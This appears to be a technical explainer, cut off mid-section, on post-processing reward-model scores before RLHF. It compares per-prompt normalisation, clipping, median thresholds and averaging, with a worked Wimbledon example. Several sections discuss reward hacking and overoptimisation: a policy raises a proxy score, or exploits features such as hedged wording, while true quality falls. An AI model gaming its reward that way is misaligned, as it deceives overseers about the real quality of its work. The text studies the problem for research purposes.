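# Post-processing reward-model scores before reinforcement learning: clipping, averaging, pass/fail thresholds and per-prompt normalisation compared

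## What does a reward model's score mean, and why alter it before training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. A training run may produce millions of answers, too many for people to judge, so developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy in this setting, so that its answers receive higher scores. The method matters most for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as writing a letter of condolence.

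Developers rarely train a policy on a reward model's raw scores. They shift, rescale or cap the scores, average several scores for the same answer, or convert each score to a pass or fail. These changes take a few lines of code, and papers often describe them in a sentence or two, but they determine which differences between answers the policy learns from. Whether a change helps depends on what the scores mean, which depends on how the reward model was trained.

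### Scores learned from comparisons

Asking people for marks out of ten works badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training. So the usual data consist of choices: a person sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Developers take a language model, fit it with a small output layer that returns one number, and train it on these choices using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. The formula is

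P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The gap between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that a judge will prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores therefore predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of judges will prefer the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 4.6 predicts 99%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

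Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over all the recorded choices. Lambert derives this loss from maximum likelihood in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 and the update is small. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the update is large. Disagreement among labelers keeps the gaps finite. For example, if 70% of them prefer one answer, the loss is lowest when that answer scores 0.85 points higher. Such disagreement is common, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

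A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one prompt would therefore leave the loss unchanged. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) state that r(x, y) + C(x) has the same training objective as r(x, y) for any function C of the prompt x. A trained network still has some offset for each prompt, but the comparisons it was trained on did not determine that offset. If a poem written for one prompt scores 3 and a proof written for another scores 1, the poem is not necessarily better, because no judge compared the two.

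The training loss constrains the gaps between scores more than it constrains their offset. Doubling every gap would change the loss, because a prediction of 73%, for example, would become 88%. Still, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) calls the scale of a comparison-trained reward model arbitrary, and that seems close enough for reinforcement learning. The unit is the log odds of a human choice, which depend on how much the judges disagreed, and nothing about log odds makes them the right unit for updating a policy.

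### What training does with the number

In each step of reinforcement learning, the policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt, to get each answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

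Suppose two answers to a prompt score 3 and 0.5 and the baseline is 2. Their advantages are +1 and −1.5, so the policy moves towards the first and away from the second. Without a baseline, both numbers are positive and the update pushes both answers up, the first six times as hard. Over enough samples the policy would still come to favour the better answer, since probabilities must sum to one, but the individual updates would be much noisier. Adding an arbitrary offset of 100 to the scores would make them far noisier still. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives this as the reason for standardising scores, since a constant shift changes the variance of the gradients but not the ranking of answers.

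Most recipes also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the policy maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the whole term is the KL penalty. One of its purposes, as Ziegler and colleagues explain, is to keep the policy from moving too far from the range of answers on which the reward model is valid.

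The penalty makes the scale of the scores matter. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty in units of score, so doubling every score at a fixed β halves the penalty's relative strength. The policy that exactly solves the penalised problem gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Rescaling the scores changes these probabilities, but adding an offset C(x) does not, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels.

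Most experiments on score processing use one of two algorithms. The first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), learns its baseline with a value model, often as large as the policy, that predicts the score to come at each point in an answer. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, as in the formula above. Its "clipping", which is unrelated to clipping scores, limits how much credit an update gets for changing the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) beyond a set amount, typically 10 to 20%.

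*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* of a course on the subject that this saves about 14 gigabytes of memory for weights alone with a 7-billion-parameter policy. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt (64 in the original experiments), subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss. Subtracting the mean removes C(x), the constant shared by all answers in a group, which the value model has to learn under PPO.

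### Three faults in the raw scores

The oldest complaint about reward-model scores is that their offsets and scales are arbitrary. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two well-known reward models score the same eight answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1's scores run from about −22 to −1, while ArmoRM's run from 0.03 to 0.08. The spreads differ by a factor of nearly four hundred, so a β that suits one model would not work for the other unless the scores are rescaled first.

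Offsets also make any rule with a fixed limit unreliable. A cap at 5 leaves a prompt's scores unchanged if they are 1, 2 and 3, but turns them into a three-way tie if they are 6, 7 and 8, though both sets of scores fit the same comparison data equally well. Wang and colleagues point out that every non-linear transformation has this problem, because the comparison data don't determine the offset C(x).

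Another worry is that differences between very high scores may be unreliable. Wang and colleagues imagine two answers, one that beats a decent reference answer 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model trained on limited, noisy comparisons probably cannot detect it reliably. Yet the gap is 2.3 points on the log-odds scale, and with β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by ten. Training also steers the policy towards the answers the reward model scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake. How much less reliable high scores are has to be measured, and the experiments on capping address this.

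The remaining fault, which Viswanathan and colleagues call oversensitivity, is that a reward model can give equally good answers very different scores. Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah both won Wimbledon titles in 2019, in the men's singles and men's doubles. Skywork V1 gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8. The gap between the two correct answers is as wide as the gap between Djokovic and Sock, so a policy trained on these scores learns to name the famous champion.

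Human preference data make some reward-model error hard to avoid. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, reports reward-model accuracy by how clear the choice was to the person making it. On Meta's own helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but in only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or the judge was unsure. The safety model's accuracy fell from 94.3% to 55.3% between the same categories on its own test set. On near-ties, the reward model is barely better than chance, but it still gives the two answers different scores, and the algorithm treats the difference as signal. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that such errors often will not average out over thousands of prompts, because they follow features of the answer, such as hedged wording, and a policy can learn any feature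 that reliably raises the score.

To measure the problem they separate two abilities that ordinary accuracy lumps together. Let u(a) be the true quality of answer a, and let ε be a tolerance: a score gap no larger than ε counts as a tie. For two answers to the same prompt,

discriminative ability: D(ε) = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε | u(a) > u(b) )

specificity: Spec(ε) = 1 − P( |r(a) − r(b)| > ε | u(a) = u(b) )

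Discriminative ability is the probability that a better answer outscores a worse one by more than the tolerance. Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within the tolerance of each other, and oversensitivity is one minus specificity. The Wimbledon example has six right answers and two wrong ones, which make twelve pairs of a better and a worse answer. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 scores the better answer higher by more than that in ten pairs, and both failures involve Farah. Its discriminative ability is therefore 83.3%, and its specificity is 25%. With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM has a discriminative ability of 58.3% and a specificity of 18.7%.

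Raising the tolerance ε increases specificity but reduces discriminative ability, and even a very good reward model can lose a lot of discriminative ability for the specificity it gains. Viswanathan and colleagues consider an idealised case in which quality comes in whole steps and the scores for each step are spread evenly around its centre without overlapping those for the next. With ε measured in steps, discriminative ability for neighbouring steps is D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2, and specificity is Spec(ε) = ε(2 − ε). At ε = 0, the ranking is perfect and specificity is zero. The average of the two measures is highest at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability has fallen to 78% and specificity has risen to 89%.

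Standard benchmarks mostly don't measure this, because they consist largely of pairs with a clear winner, where accuracy is the same as discriminative ability. The best reward models reach 94% on RewardBench, a common test, and 84% on its successor. Viswanathan and colleagues measured four popular reward models on the part of the successor that includes several correct answers per prompt, using a tolerance of a tenth of the normalised score range. Discriminative ability was between 93% and 99%, but specificity was between 35% and 45%.

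Specificity assumes that answers can be exactly equal in quality. This is easy to accept for answers that name a Wimbledon champion, but more debatable for essays. Viswanathan and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. Anyone who thinks quality is continuous will regard some of the measured oversensitivity as information about real differences in quality.

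### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Reward hacking means raising the score without raising the quality that the score should measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it without paying for large numbers of human labels. They replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, using PPO with no KL penalty, and separately scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

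The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the runs (this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and so did more comparisons, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. The same rise and fall appeared when the researchers skipped reinforcement learning and simply picked the answer with the highest proxy score out of n samples.

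In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this may depend on their settings. If the result holds more widely, the KL penalty, which is the usual safeguard, does not correct the faults in the scores.

Suppose the proxy score is true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for high proxy scores then partly selects for lucky noise, so only a fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) of the apparent gain is real, or half if the variances are equal. True quality still rises with the proxy score, but by less. The observed fall in quality therefore requires either noise that doesn't fit these assumptions or systematic error in the proxy. This is a reason to be careful with remedies that only average noise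 away.

In this experiment, "quality" means the score given by the gold model, which is itself a reward model with the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies. In real development, by contrast, the Llama 2 team saw no divergence when it checked its policies against an additional, more general reward model. The team guessed that updating the models frequently was helping to prevent it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, allowing more divergence adds nothing to the achievable gain and risks overoptimisation. Collecting more data raises this limit slowly,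 since ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 to the useful KL divergence. Their tests selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers and did not run PPO or GRPO, so it is still a conjecture that the law holds for a full training run.

### From one shift for all prompts to one for each

Score processing is older than RLHF for language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. They normalised the rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation because comparisons do not determine the rewards' absolute level. The 2018 Atari study did the same every 100,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers chose that value by trial and error and noted that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale.

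Ziegler and colleagues applied the same practice to text in 2019, normalising the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over answers from the starting model to keep its scale consistent across training. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a freshly randomised final layer, so without normalisation the scale of the reward could have changed with each retraining. Their code also included an optional step that rescaled rewards within each small batch. As *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) documents, this step divided by the standard deviation and then added the mean back, which changed the scale but not the mean.

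In 2022, InstructGPT's developers added a single constant to the reward model's scores so that answers written by their human labelers scored 0 on average. They described no rescaling. For Llama 2, a year later, Meta combined two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. It used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta then undid the sigmoid that had squeezed these scores between 0 and 1, and whitened the results, shifting and rescaling them to mean 0 and variance 1. Its stated reasons were to increase stability and to balance the reward properly with the KL penalty.

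Ziegler and colleagues and the InstructGPT team describe shifting the rewards for all prompts by the same amount, which sets the overall average but leaves each prompt's C(x) in place. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) instead describes earlier work as setting the expected reward to zero for every prompt.

GRPO made the shift specific to each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* justifies this on the grounds that reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Developers who use GRPO now routinely normalise within the group, though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation. For PPO, Lambert teaches whitening the advantages across a batch. This steadies the size of the updates, but it happens after the KL penalty has entered the reward, so it cannot correct a poor balance between the penalty and the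 reward-model score. Some developers deal with the offset earlier, while training the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points to an option in TRL, an open-source training library, that penalises the reward model if its average score strays from zero.

All these operations shift or rescale a prompt's scores together. The gap between Farah's score and Djokovic's therefore stays the same size relative to the gaps between other answers, and an implausibly high score stays proportionally as far above the rest. Changing these relative gaps requires a method that treats some gaps differently from others or starts with more accurate scores.

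## What does each method do to the same set of scores?

The Wimbledon prompt is small enough to work through by hand. The scores are those that Viswanathan and colleagues report for Skywork V1, but the calculations are original and do not appear in their paper. They cover seven answers and leave out Simona Halep, a correct answer whose exact score is unavailable. (The reported discriminative ability implies only that it is above −15.8.)

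| Answer | Correct? | Raw score | Normalised | Clipped | Clipped, then normalised | Above median | Above median, then normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djokovic | yes | −1.3 | 1.39 | −4.4 | 1.30 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Strýcová | yes | −1.7 | 1.34 | −4.4 | 1.30 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Hsieh | yes | −8.2 | 0.52 | −8.2 | 0.73 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Cabal | yes | −15.4 | −0.38 | −15.4 | −0.37 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Sock | no | −18.8 | −0.81 | −18.8 | −0.88 | 0 | −0.87 |
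| Farah | yes | −19.3 | −0.87 | −19.3 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Hingis | no | −21.9 | −1.20 | −20.3 | −1.12 | 0 | −0.87 |

### Normalising, clipping and cutting at the median

The seven scores have a mean of −12.4 and a standard deviation of 8.0. Normalising subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, so Djokovic gets an advantage of (−1.3 + 12.4) / 8.0 = 1.39. (Some code computes the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which makes every advantage here about 7% smaller.) If a perfect grader gave 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, each of the five correct answers would get an advantage of +0.63 and each of the two wrong ones would get −1.58. With Skywork's scores, the update raises Djokovic more than twice as much as it should. It also lowers two correct answers, Cabal and Farah, and lowers Farah slightly more than the wrong answer Sock.

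Clipping needs a limit, and the table uses one standard deviation either side of the mean, which is tight but makes the effect visible. Viswanathan and colleagues clip the 20% of scores in the tails. Djokovic and Strýcová now tie at −4.4, as two correct answers should, and Hingis rises to −20.3. GRPO then normalises the clipped scores. Because clipping has reduced the standard deviation from 8.0 to 6.6, the normalised scores of the unclipped answers change too. Hsieh rises from 0.52 to 0.73, while Farah falls from −0.87 to −0.96, so the update pushes Farah down harder even though that answer is correct.

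A median threshold gives 1 to answers above the group's median and 0 to the rest. The median here is Cabal's own score, so Cabal fails, along with Farah and the two wrong answers. Cabal would pass if a score equal to the median counted as a pass, so in a group with an odd number of answers, the rule for ties can decide whether one of them passes. If Halep were added back, four of the eight would pass, and two correct answers would still fail. The threshold removes the one reversal in Skywork's ranking, since Farah and Sock now tie, but it also ties three pairs of a correct and a wrong answer that Skywork had in the right order.

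The resulting advantages have a correlation with the perfect grader's of 0.63 for the normalised scores, 0.63 after clipping and 0.55 after the median cut. One prompt is far too little to rank the methods by, but it does show a general limit. None of these methods can put Farah above Sock, because none of them ever turns the lower of two scores into the higher one. They can turn a wrong order into a tie, but reversing it takes information that the original score doesn't contain.

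### Why averaging cannot repair a shared mistake

Averaging brings in more information. In dropout averaging, as Viswanathan and colleagues use it, the reward model scores each answer four times, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and the mean replaces the single score. This helps if random error in a single score put the answers in the wrong order.

Suppose instead that the readings of each answer scatter around its published score with a standard deviation of 2 points. Farah then scores above Sock 43% of the time on a single reading, 36% on the average of four readings and 4% on the average of a hundred. Averaging converges on the reward model's mean score for each answer, and here those means rank the two answers in the wrong order, so taking more readings makes the wrong ranking more likely.

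Averaging different reward models can do better, though in the Wimbledon scores it corrects only one of ArmoRM's two errors. ArmoRM gives Cabal 0.031, Farah 0.032 and Sock 0.035, so it ranks both correct answers below the wrong one. Skywork ranks only Farah below Sock. Normalising each model's seven scores and averaging the two results gives Cabal −0.54, Sock −0.64 and Farah −0.76. Cabal moves back above Sock because Skywork's normalised gap between them is larger than ArmoRM's. Farah stays below Sock because both models score it lower, and no choice of positive weights would change that.

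### Shifts and positive scales cancel

Some changes to the scores have no effect at all once GRPO has normalised them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give a short proof. Write the normalised score of answer i as

Zᵢ(r) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Now replace every score r by u = a·r + b, with a positive. The constant b raises each score and the mean equally, so it drops out of the numerator, leaving a·(rᵢ − mean(r)). The standard deviation becomes a·std(r). Dividing top and bottom by a gives

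Zᵢ(u) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε/a).

This is the old advantage with ε replaced by ε/a. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation removes b but leaves a, so doubling the scores doubles the advantages.

*ViRA* (2026) proves that the cancellation holds even when every prompt has its own shift and scale. Full normalisation therefore removes both the offset C(x) and the difference in units between Skywork and ArmoRM. If the algorithm instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, only a scale common to all the prompts cancels. *SetGRPO* (2026) checks the rule by shifting and rescaling the scores while holding the answers and the policy fixed, and the training coefficients stay the same.

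GRPO's normalisation removes any shift or rescaling of the scores, so it can undo a correction. Cai and colleagues study verifiers, programs that mark an answer as pass or fail and sometimes get it wrong. If a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of correct ones, their formula replaces a pass by 1.29 and a fail by −0.14, which makes the score right on average. But any two numbers, with the higher one for a pass, are a shifted and rescaled 1 and 0, so the corrected scores would give the same update as the uncorrected ones after GRPO's normalisation. Cai and colleagues therefore leave that normalisation out. They compute the advantage directly from the corrected score and, if they rescale it, use a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) points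 out that, for the same reason, a bonus in proportion to correctness adds nothing to a pass/fail reward. The bonus can matter with graded scores, because adding it does more than shift and rescale them.

Per-prompt normalisation can also cancel the small weight, say 0.1, that a developer gives a bonus to limit its influence. This can happen when every attempt at a task fails, because the main reward is then the same for all of them and the bonus may be most of what varies. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this in language-model agents trained with GRPO, where a deliberately small signal produced full-sized advantages. When ordinary scores are nearly tied, normalisation enlarges the differences between them in the same way.

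### Curves keep the order but can change the better policy

Shifts and positive scales are harmless in another sense. Reinforcement learning raises the policy's average reward, and if every reward r becomes a·r + b, every policy's average J becomes a·J + b. As *Learning to Compress Graphs via Dual Agents for Consistent Topological Robustness Evaluation* (2025) sets out, the order of policies by average reward stays the same. (A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient breaks this for the scale, though not for the shift.)

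A curved function offers no such guarantee, even if it preserves the order of all the answers. Consider two policies for the Wimbledon prompt. The steady one always answers Hsieh, which is correct. The gambler answers Djokovic three times in four and Sock the fourth time, so it is wrong a quarter of the time. Their average rewards, again calculated from Skywork's scores, are:

| Score used | Steady policy | Gambler | Higher average |
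|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −8.20 | −5.68 | gambler |
| Clipped at one standard deviation | −8.20 | −8.01 | gambler |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on Hsieh | −0.69 | −2.65 | steady policy |
| Above median | 1 | 0.75 | steady policy |

The third row uses the transformation Wang and colleagues propose, log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. It is close to a straight line well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. Djokovic's lead of 6.9 points over Hsieh therefore shrinks to 0.69, while Sock's deficit of 10.6 points shrinks only to 9.9. The gambler now has to pick Djokovic more than 93% of the time to come out ahead, up from 61% with raw scores.

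A curve that grows steeper has the opposite effect. If the gambler tosses a fair coin between Djokovic and Sock, the steady policy has the higher raw score on average, −8.2 to −10.1. Replacing each score r with exp(r/10) also keeps every answer in order, but it puts the gambler ahead, 0.52 to 0.44. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) deliberately widens some gaps to separate candidates that are hard for a critic to tell apart. It applies its curve to scores already standardised within each prompt, and uses a power function rather than the hyperbolic sine, whose exponential growth makes it more sensitive to spuriously large scores.

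The shape of the function matters because the KL penalty restrains the policy and because one network has to handle many prompts. A policy that could put all its probability on one answer would choose Djokovic under any strictly increasing function, since that answer would always have the top score. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the optimal policy for raw scores multiplies the probability of Djokovic relative to Hsieh by about 990. For the centred log-sigmoid the factor is 2, so it distorts the balance between these two correct answers far less. Farah and Sock are on the nearly straight part of the curve, so the odds of one relative to the other are nearly the same under both methods.

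With a group of two answers, full normalisation also removes the curve. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that the higher score becomes +1 and the lower −1 whatever the gap, so only the sign of the difference remains. Djokovic against Farah and Sock against Farah therefore produce advantages of the same size.

### Clipping before and after normalising

Normalising cancels earlier shifts and rescaling but not clipping or nonlinear transformations, so the order of the steps can change the result. If clipping comes first, a fixed cap of 0 would leave Skywork's raw scores unchanged but tie all of ArmoRM's, which are positive. Clipping after normalising avoids this because the limit is then a number of standard deviations, which means the same for both reward models.

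With limits of plus and minus 1, normalising first and then clipping gives Djokovic and Strýcová 1, gives Hingis −1, and leaves the other four normalised scores unchanged. Clipping raw scores at one standard deviation from the mean creates the same ties. The two orders differ only in what happens after clipping. When normalisation comes first, the clipped values go straight to the policy, and they average −0.08 instead of zero. When clipping comes first, GRPO then centres and rescales the clipped scores, which is how Hsieh got 0.73. A developer who normalises the scores, clips them and then passes them to unmodified GRPO also gets the second result.

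Outliers are a stronger reason to clip before normalising. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives Djokovic +100. The standard deviation jumps from 8.0 to 40.5 and the mean rises to 2.1. Djokovic's advantage grows only from 1.39 to 2.42, but Strýcová's falls from 1.34 to −0.09, so the update now makes the second-best answer less likely. Clipping the advantages after normalising would reduce Djokovic's to 1 but leave Strýcová's at −0.09. Capping the raw score at 0 before normalising brings Strýcová's back to 1.28. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) describes how normalisation hides the size of an anomaly and spreads its effect over the rest of the group. Measuring deviations from a more robust centre, such as the median, does not fix this if the outlier still inflates the scale that divides them.

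Clipping after normalisation may also have no effect. In a group of N answers, no normalised score can exceed √(N − 1), the value that *ViRA* derives for a single answer whose score differs from an otherwise tied group. For eight answers the limit is 2.65, so a cap of 3 standard deviations never takes effect. That cap can only change scores in groups of more than ten answers.

When clipping early, the limit is hard to choose. A fixed limit doesn't account for the arbitrary offsets in the scores. A limit of one standard deviation above the group's mean moves with the outlier, and is 42.6 in the example with +100. A percentile of the group's scores seems better, because it depends much less on how extreme the outlier is.

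For a similar reason, the offset has to be removed before a curve is applied. The log-sigmoid leaves 6.7 of the 6.9 points between Djokovic and Hsieh when applied to Skywork's raw scores. If every score were 20 points higher, the same function would shrink the gap to less than 0.00001. Wang and colleagues subtract the reference answer's score before they apply the curve, so the added 20 would cancel.

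When developers combine several reward models, they should normalise each model's scores before adding them. The sum of Skywork's and ArmoRM's raw scores ranks the seven answers the same way Skywork does alone, because ArmoRM's scores differ by at most 0.053. Multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 changes only their unit, but it puts Sock ahead of Cabal in the sum, 16.2 to 15.6. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that such reversals can happen when GRPO sums rewards before normalising them, and that normalising each reward separately makes the total independent of the rewards' units.

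With a single reward model, a median threshold makes most of these choices irrelevant. Shifting the scores, multiplying them by a positive number or applying a strictly increasing curve before the threshold leaves the same answers above the median. The size of an outlier doesn't matter either, so the same three answers pass even with Djokovic at +100.

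## What does normalising within each prompt change?

The full version of per-prompt normalisation, which GRPO uses, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The mean-only version leaves out the division. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed the division from GRPO, changed how the loss treats long answers, and called the result Dr. GRPO. Subtracting the mean causes little argument, but the division is disputed because it enlarges small differences in score. This helps when those differences reflect real differences in quality and does harm when they are noise.

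### Subtracting the mean

Subtracting the group's mean removes the prompt's arbitrary offset and makes the updates less noisy. But the mean includes the score of the answer under judgement, so a high-scoring answer raises its own baseline. Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, a method for selecting training problems, show that this is harmless. In a group of k answers,

rⱼ − mean(r) = (1 − 1/k) · (rⱼ − mean of the other scores).

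With eight answers per prompt, subtracting the mean of all eight scores gives each answer an advantage seven eighths as large as subtracting the mean of the other seven. This makes the average update slightly smaller but doesn't change its direction.

Subtracting only each prompt's mean score leaves the spread of the scores unchanged. A reward model trained on comparisons gives scores in log odds, so they spread widely where judges agree and bunch together where judges disagree. If its scores for code spread ten times as widely as its scores for condolence letters, the advantages for code are ten times as large, and most of each update goes into improving the code.

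### Equal weight for every prompt

The division removes this imbalance. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a group's weight by the sum of its squared advantages. After full normalisation, that sum is G − 1 for any group of G answers whose scores are not all tied (using the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator, and ignoring ε), so every such group of eight answers has a weight of 7. If all prompts share one scale instead, a group's weight is proportional to the variance of its scores, so the code prompt would count a hundred times as much as the letter.

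The size of a prompt's advantages relative to those of other prompts matters more than their absolute size. Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts its steps to the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying every advantage in training by the same number changes little apart from the balance with the KL penalty. Multiplying only one prompt's advantages by ten does change what the policy learns, because it gives that prompt more weight relative to the others.

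Giving every prompt equal weight has a drawback, because it discards how far apart the scores in a group were. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a group that scores 0, 0.5 and 1 with a group that scores 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Full normalisation turns both into −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The first group probably contains a good answer and a bad one, and the second looks like a three-way tie, but the policy receives the same update from each.

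### When the differences are noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a training method called DARLING, uses a simple model to describe the problem. Each score rᵢ is the answer's true quality fᵢ plus noise εᵢ with variance τ², so the variance of a group's scores is roughly Var(f) + τ². If all the answers are equally good, Var(f) is zero and the advantages consist entirely of noise, but dividing by the standard deviation still makes them as large overall as any other group's advantages.

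Suppose a batch has two prompts, and the scores for each contain noise with variance 1. The first prompt's answers differ in quality with variance 4, while the second's are equally good. If we only subtract each prompt's mean score, the second prompt supplies one sixth of the batch's squared advantages, and noise makes up 33% of the total. If we also divide by each prompt's standard deviation, the second prompt supplies half, and noise makes up 60%.

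Random errors would mainly slow training, but reward-model errors often depend on features such as hedged wording. When the answers to a prompt are otherwise equal, such a feature may account for most of the difference in their scores. Dividing by the spread of those scores then makes a small advantage for the feature affect training as much as a large one would.

Measurements from agent training are consistent with this. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models on puzzles and other multi-step tasks. They sorted prompts into six buckets by the variance of the rewards within each prompt and measured how strongly each bucket's rewards influenced the policy. The influence grew with the variance but remained substantial in the lowest bucket, even though the rewards there carried almost no useful information.

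Noise in the scores can also change the sign of an answer's advantage. Weng and colleagues took 100 prompts with 16 fixed answers each and had a language model score every group ten times. The sign flipped between repeated scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding automatic checks for explicit constraints, such as word counts, cut this to 11.8%. The answers to these prompts differed in how many constraints they met, so signs may well flip more often in groups whose answers are nearly tied. Dividing by the group's standard deviation never changes a sign, but it makes an update with the wrong sign much larger when the group's scores are close together.

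Dropping the division helps only if the noisy groups have narrower spreads than the others, but the spreads are similar for the Wimbledon prompt. The Skywork scores of the five correct answers in the earlier table have a standard deviation of 7.2, compared with 8.0 for all seven answers. Even under the mean-only version, a group of only correct answers would therefore get nearly as much weight as a mixed group, and the policy would still learn to prefer Djokovic to Farah. Neither version of normalisation corrects oversensitivity this large.

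### Changes of direction

Within one group, the division multiplies every advantage by the same positive number, which changes the size of that group's update but not its direction. Training averages the updates from many groups, and each group has its own divisor, so the division can change the direction of the average update.

Yang and colleagues prove this with a small example. A policy chooses with equal probability among three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 1.33, so the answer with reward 1 is below average and training should make it less likely. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the three answers' logits (the raw numbers the policy converts into probabilities) is (−4, −1, +5)/9.

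When training uses groups of two, full normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores. The middle answer therefore gains as much when paired with the worst answer as it loses when paired with the best, and the average update for the worst, middle and best answers is proportional to (−2, 0, +2)/9. Larger groups reduce this distortion because the standard deviation varies less from one group to the next.

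A second distortion persists however large the group is. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to forecast events by assigning a probability to each outcome. It uses the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. On average, this score is best when the model reports the true probabilities. All forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the luck of that outcome affects the whole group.

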